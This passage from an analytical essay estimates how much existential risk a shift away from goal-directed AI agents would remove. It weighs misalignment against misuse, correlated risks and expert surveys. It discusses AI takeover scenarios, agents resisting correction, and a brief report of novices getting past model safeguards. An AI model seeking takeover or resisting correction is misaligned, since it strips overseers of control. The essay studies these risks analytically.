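| Agents 10%, full adoption, no side effects | 22.0% | 14.2% | 35% |
| The same, but the paradigm holds with probability 0.6 | 22.0% | 17.3% | 21% |
| The same, with more misuse and concentrated control | 22.0% | 18.9% | 14% |
| Agents 50%, full adoption, no side effects | 56.7% | 17.7% | 69% |

### Which assumptions matter most

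How much of the total risk the choice moves depends most on the starting risk from agents. The next table varies that risk and leaves the other four unchanged. The last column combines the 0.6 chance of holding with the same two side effects.

| Risk from misaligned agents | Share moved with full adoption and no side effects | Share moved with both problems |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | −4% |
| 10% | 35% | 14% |
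| 20% | 51% | 25% |
| 50% | 69% | 39% |

The negative figure means that the change makes the world more dangerous. With these side effects, that happens whenever the risk from agents starts below about 3.4%. Even a change without side effects halves the total risk only if the risk from agents starts at 19% or more. Much of the dispute between Drexler's side and Nielsen's could therefore come from different guesses about that starting risk alone.

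Doubling all four of the other risks would have the opposite effect, lowering the trouble-free share from 35% to about 20%.

Nine tenths is also a generous estimate of how much agent risk would disappear. It assumes that services don't start to act together like an agent and that nobody wraps a predictor in a program that pursues goals. If the change removed only half of the agent risk, it would move 20% of the total risk. The estimate might need to be lower for Russell's machines than for services or predictors.

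Multiplying the result by the chance that the paradigm holds can mislead, because a 60% chance that everyone adopts the paradigm is very different from adoption by 60% of developers. If most of the danger comes from the two most reckless companies, persuading the six most careful ones does little to reduce the risk. Side effects may also persist if the change fails. Suppose that developers return to agents after years in which cheap services have spread dangerous skills and a few companies have taken over the market. If misuse then stays at 6% and concentrated control at 5%, the 14% in the worked example becomes about 10%.

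### Does avoiding agents make misuse easier?

The rise in misuse in the example represents a trade-off that *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) examines at length. The paper considers AGI that far surpasses people at every kind of intellectual work. Such a system may take over if its goals differ from what people want. Making it do what its operators want seems to create a danger of misuse, because the operators can then use it to dominate everybody else, which they could hardly do with a system that ignored them.

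The philosopher Simon Friederich has argued that this follows from what alignment means, since a completely aligned system does whatever its operators want. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that goes too far, because the result depends on whom the system is aligned with. A system aligned only with a company's managers gives no weight to anyone else's interests, while one aligned with every being whose interests count morally would leave none of them out. Alignment can also be partial, or it can be static, meaning that the system's goals match its operators' current goals but won't change with them. A static system would therefore not be enough for a plotter whose plans will change over two years.

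In practice they still expect a trade-off, because the main alignment methods work for almost any purpose. A company can train a model on human feedback to be harmless, and somebody else with access to the model can use the same method to make it harmful.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's argument is mostly about alignment, but a footnote applies the same reasoning to agency, which is what a change of paradigm alters. An AGI that firmly aimed to resist misuse would probably succeed, given its abilities. A system with no goals cannot resist on its own, which removes one obstacle to misuse. They conclude that lower agency plausibly reduces the risk from misalignment and raises the risk from misuse.

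That conclusion is weaker than it looks because the AI of 2025 and 2026 does little to prevent misuse. Most novices in the computer-based biology trial reported little trouble getting past the models' safeguards. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung themselves say that today's agents are particularly easy to attack and can do more damage than a chatbot when misused. For such systems, fewer agents would probably mean less misuse.

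An agent that could resist everyone who tried to misuse it could also resist people who were trying to correct it, and it would need good judgement to tell them apart. Many safety researchers want AI to be corrigible, meaning that people can change its goals, but anyone who can change its goals can also make them worse. The trade-off is therefore between non-agentic AI and an incorruptible agent that cautious developers have good reason not to build.

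Services also hinder attackers, because somebody has to combine them. This difficulty could outweigh the loss of an agent's resistance, at least for unskilled attackers.

The direction of the effect is therefore uncertain, and misuse could fall. With full adoption and everything else as in the first example:

| Misuse under the new paradigm | Share moved |
|---|---|
| 3% | 40% |
| 4% (no change) | 35% |
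| 6% | 27% |
| 12.7% | 0% |

Misuse would have to more than triple to cancel the benefit. Losing an agent's resistance seems unlikely to cause that alone. Complacency might, if governments and companies decided that AI without goals was safe enough to publish without restrictions, but they can avoid that mistake however AI is built.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also look for measures that reduce one risk without raising the other. Their candidates are mostly social, such as easing competitive races, requiring outside tests before release, making companies liable for harm, and checking who companies' customers are. In the worked example, measures that cut each of the five risks by only a quarter would lower *R* to 16.9%, because they apply to every route. That is the same level as full adoption of the new paradigm with both side effects, though the comparison doesn't account for which would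 be easier to achieve.

### Risks that rise and fall together

The formula treats the five routes as unrelated, but all of them become more likely if AI becomes very capable, and a hurried race between companies or countries would make most of them worse.

Even if all five risks depend on how capable AI becomes, this has little effect on how they compare, because greater capability raises them all in proportion. Suppose there is an even chance that AI becomes powerful enough to be dangerous. If it does, each risk is twice as large as in the example, and if it doesn't, each is zero. The average of each risk is unchanged, *R* is 20.1%, and the trouble-free share is 33% instead of 35%.

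Recklessness could matter more, because a world careless enough to lose control of its agents is probably also careless about laboratory safety, cyber defence and preventing coups. In the original example, 13.3% of the worlds saved from an agent catastrophe suffer a different one. If that figure were 40%, with the probability of each route to catastrophe unchanged, the choice would move about 28% of the total risk.

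In principle, the share could be anything from 0% to 64%, depending on how the catastrophes overlap. It is 0% if every world where the change prevents an agent takeover would suffer one of the other catastrophes anyway. It reaches 64% if the other four catastrophes always occur in the same worlds, and agents almost never take over in those worlds. Neither extreme is plausible, but the range is too wide for decimal places to be meaningful.

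The risks could also be anti-correlated, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest. If no world would suffer more than one of the five catastrophes, *R* would fall from 24% to 15%, and the share moved would be about 38%. Such anti-correlation makes the change slightly more valuable, because people who escape the agents are then safe from the other four catastrophes. It is easy to confuse with a side effect, in which avoiding agents increases misuse and makes the change less valuable.

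### A tenth of a large risk or nine tenths of a small one

Near the end of *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo points out that cutting a 50% risk by a tenth removes 5 percentage points, while cutting a 5% risk by nine tenths removes only 4.5. He was asking what technical researchers should work on if the first superintelligence were a system of services. He expected unified agents to follow and to be far more likely to cause an existential catastrophe, so he thought researchers should still concentrate on agents unless the dangers of services were much easier to reduce. He was less confident of this than of his other claims.

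The comparison favours Ngo's view even more if the same world faces both risks. Independent risks of 50% and 5% give a total risk of 52.5%. Cutting the larger by a tenth lowers the total by 4.75 percentage points. Cutting the smaller by nine tenths lowers it by only 2.25 points, because in half the cases where this prevents the smaller catastrophe, the larger one happens anyway.

By this arithmetic, the largest risk matters most, so it supports work on agents only for people who already think agents are the largest risk. In the worked example, the other four risks together come to 13.3%, more than the 10% from agents. Halving each of the four would cut the total risk by 27%, and cutting each by two thirds would reduce it by 35%, as much as a trouble-free change of paradigm would. But that would take progress on four quite different problems, so a single change to AI design could still be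 the better option.

Ngo's comparison also shows why the share of risk moved can mislead. If agents pose a 50% risk and a half-hearted change removes only a tenth of it, the share moved is under 8%. That is smaller than the 14% in the worked example, even though the half-hearted change lowers the total risk by more, 4.3 percentage points rather than 3.1. A government deciding whether to act should look at the reduction in percentage points and the cost. The share is useful for the narrower question of how much of the problem would be left.

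### What experts have guessed

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, notes that there is fortunately little empirical evidence about AI catastrophes, so experts often rely on their best guesses. Some surveys have asked for separate guesses about different routes to catastrophe.

#### An early survey of safety researchers

The people behind an online survey in August 2020 sent it to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance and got 75 replies. They asked respondents to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and then to say how likely each of several scenarios was to have been the cause:

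| Scenario | Median answer |
|---|---|
| One hostile AI system quickly becomes able to dominate the world | 10–12.5% |
| Several AI systems, accidentally trained to seek influence, take over | 10–12.5% |
| AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure, and people lose influence | 10–12.5% |
| AI developments lead to a disastrous war between people | 10–12.5% |
| People deliberately misuse AI | 10–12.5% |
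| Something else | 20% |

Respondents disagreed widely despite the similar medians. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70% or more, yet 89% gave 10% or less to at least two scenarios. The median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 (completely uncertain) to 6 (completely certain).

The first three scenarios all involve misaligned AI, and the median respondent gave them 50% in total. A change of paradigm might not prevent the third, because bounded services can also optimize for bad measures, as Christiano's argument implies. The average answers were higher than the medians, at roughly 15% for each named scenario. On those averages, removing nine tenths of the risk from the first two scenarios would cut the total risk by about 27%, and doing the same for all three would cut it by about 40%. Both figures ignore side effects, the chance that people escape one catastrophe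 only to suffer another, and any risk from agents counted under "something else".

These answers are out of date. Respondents gave them before ChatGPT existed, and 69% said they had already lowered their estimate for the first scenario since entering the field. The question also covered only existential catastrophes, which leaves out some of the worst outcomes of misuse.

#### Twenty-four risks over five years

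Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed recent estimates in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for a Delphi study, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025. For each of 24 risks, experts who claimed relevant knowledge divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk.

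They did this for two scenarios. In the first, governments and companies carry on as they are, and in the second they take "pragmatic and cost-effective" steps against AI risks. The average probabilities of catastrophic harm by late 2030 included:

| Risk | Carrying on as now | With pragmatic steps |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons, cyberattacks and mass harm | 21% | 12% |
| Centralised power and unfairly shared benefits | 18% | 11% |
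| AI pursuing goals that conflict with people's | 17% | 9% |

When all 272 experts could each name three top concerns from the full list, 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks and 23.5% chose centralised power. Misalignment was not among the five most common choices.

To illustrate, we can put the three risks into the formula. If things carry on as they are now, *R* is 46%. Removing nine tenths of the misalignment risk lowers *R* to 36%, which cuts the total risk by a share of about 21%, and adding other routes would reduce that share further. The pragmatic steps lower *R* to 29%, a share of 38%. On these figures, fairly ordinary precautions against all three risks lower *R* more than nearly eliminating one of them. That supports the argument for measures that work on every route, although the experts may have had very different precautions in mind, because Saeri and colleagues deliberately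 kept the description brief.

The 46% total should not be taken as a forecast. Saeri and colleagues warn that nobody assessed the probability of at least one catastrophe and that the outcomes are likely to be correlated. Their categories also overlap. "Dangerous capabilities", which received the highest probability (21.5%), covers harm through misuse, misalignment and accidents, so it doesn't belong to any single route.

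The study's definition of a catastrophe also includes events far smaller than the ones discussed here. More than a million deaths would qualify, but so would $100 billion in damage, which a single severe hurricane can cause. The category for centralised power includes unequal benefits as well as seizures of control, so its 18% is not the probability of a coup.

#### Higher thresholds and longer periods

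The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) uses a much stricter definition. It surveyed AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, in May and June 2026. A catastrophe had to kill more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert's probability of AI causing one depended heavily on how fast AI advances before 2030:

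| By | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work. The scenarios therefore differ mostly in ability. Comparing them suggests that experts expect ability to make a very large difference, but it doesn't show what a safer paradigm with equal abilities would achieve.

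The survey did not break this risk down by cause, but it did cover the likely causes of a much smaller event, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert put the chance of such an event by 2050 at 62%. Forecasters most often expected it to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. Transport accidents and deliberate weaponisation ranked lower. None of these requires a system with goals of its own, but the most likely causes could be different for a disaster that kills 800 million people.

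The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* covers only one route. In it, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters estimated the risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The experts expected this risk to increase substantially if language models reached certain scores on tests. An estimate for one year can't go straight into the formula beside an estimate for a century, because risk accumulates over time. A constant risk of 0.2% a year, for example, becomes about 4% over 20 years. The study's threshold of 100,000 deaths is also far below the other survey's.

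### How much to trust the numbers

The surveys' definitions and periods differ too much to combine one survey's estimate of the risk from agents with another's estimate of the risk from misuse. Within a single survey, the share moved is more reliable than the probabilities behind it. Critics often say that people who study AI risk exaggerate it, and Saeri and colleagues accept that this may be true of their panel. If all five probabilities in the worked example were twice as high as they should be, correcting them would only change the trouble-free share from 35% to 36%. The share could change more if the panel exaggerated one route more than another.

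That kind of error is likely. In the Delphi study, experts rated risks in their own fields, such as misalignment or weapons, so each estimate came from a different group with its own habits and worries. The published intervals don't capture this problem. The interval for weapons and cyberattacks, 15% to 28%, shows how far the average might move with a different sample of similar experts, but not whether such experts tend to be right. Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophic outcomes, and misalignment and centralised power are among the risks with no historical record to settle that disagreement.

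None of these surveys asked how the risks would change if developers avoided agents. A better survey would ask the same people for the probability of any AI catastrophe by 2100 in two worlds with equally capable AI, one where developers build monolithic agents and one where they don't. If the answers were 20% and 15%, the choice would move a quarter of the total risk by their estimate, with side effects and overlap between the routes already included. A third question could ask how likely developers in the second world are to keep avoiding such agents. Although the answers would still be guesses, they would directly address the effect of the choice.
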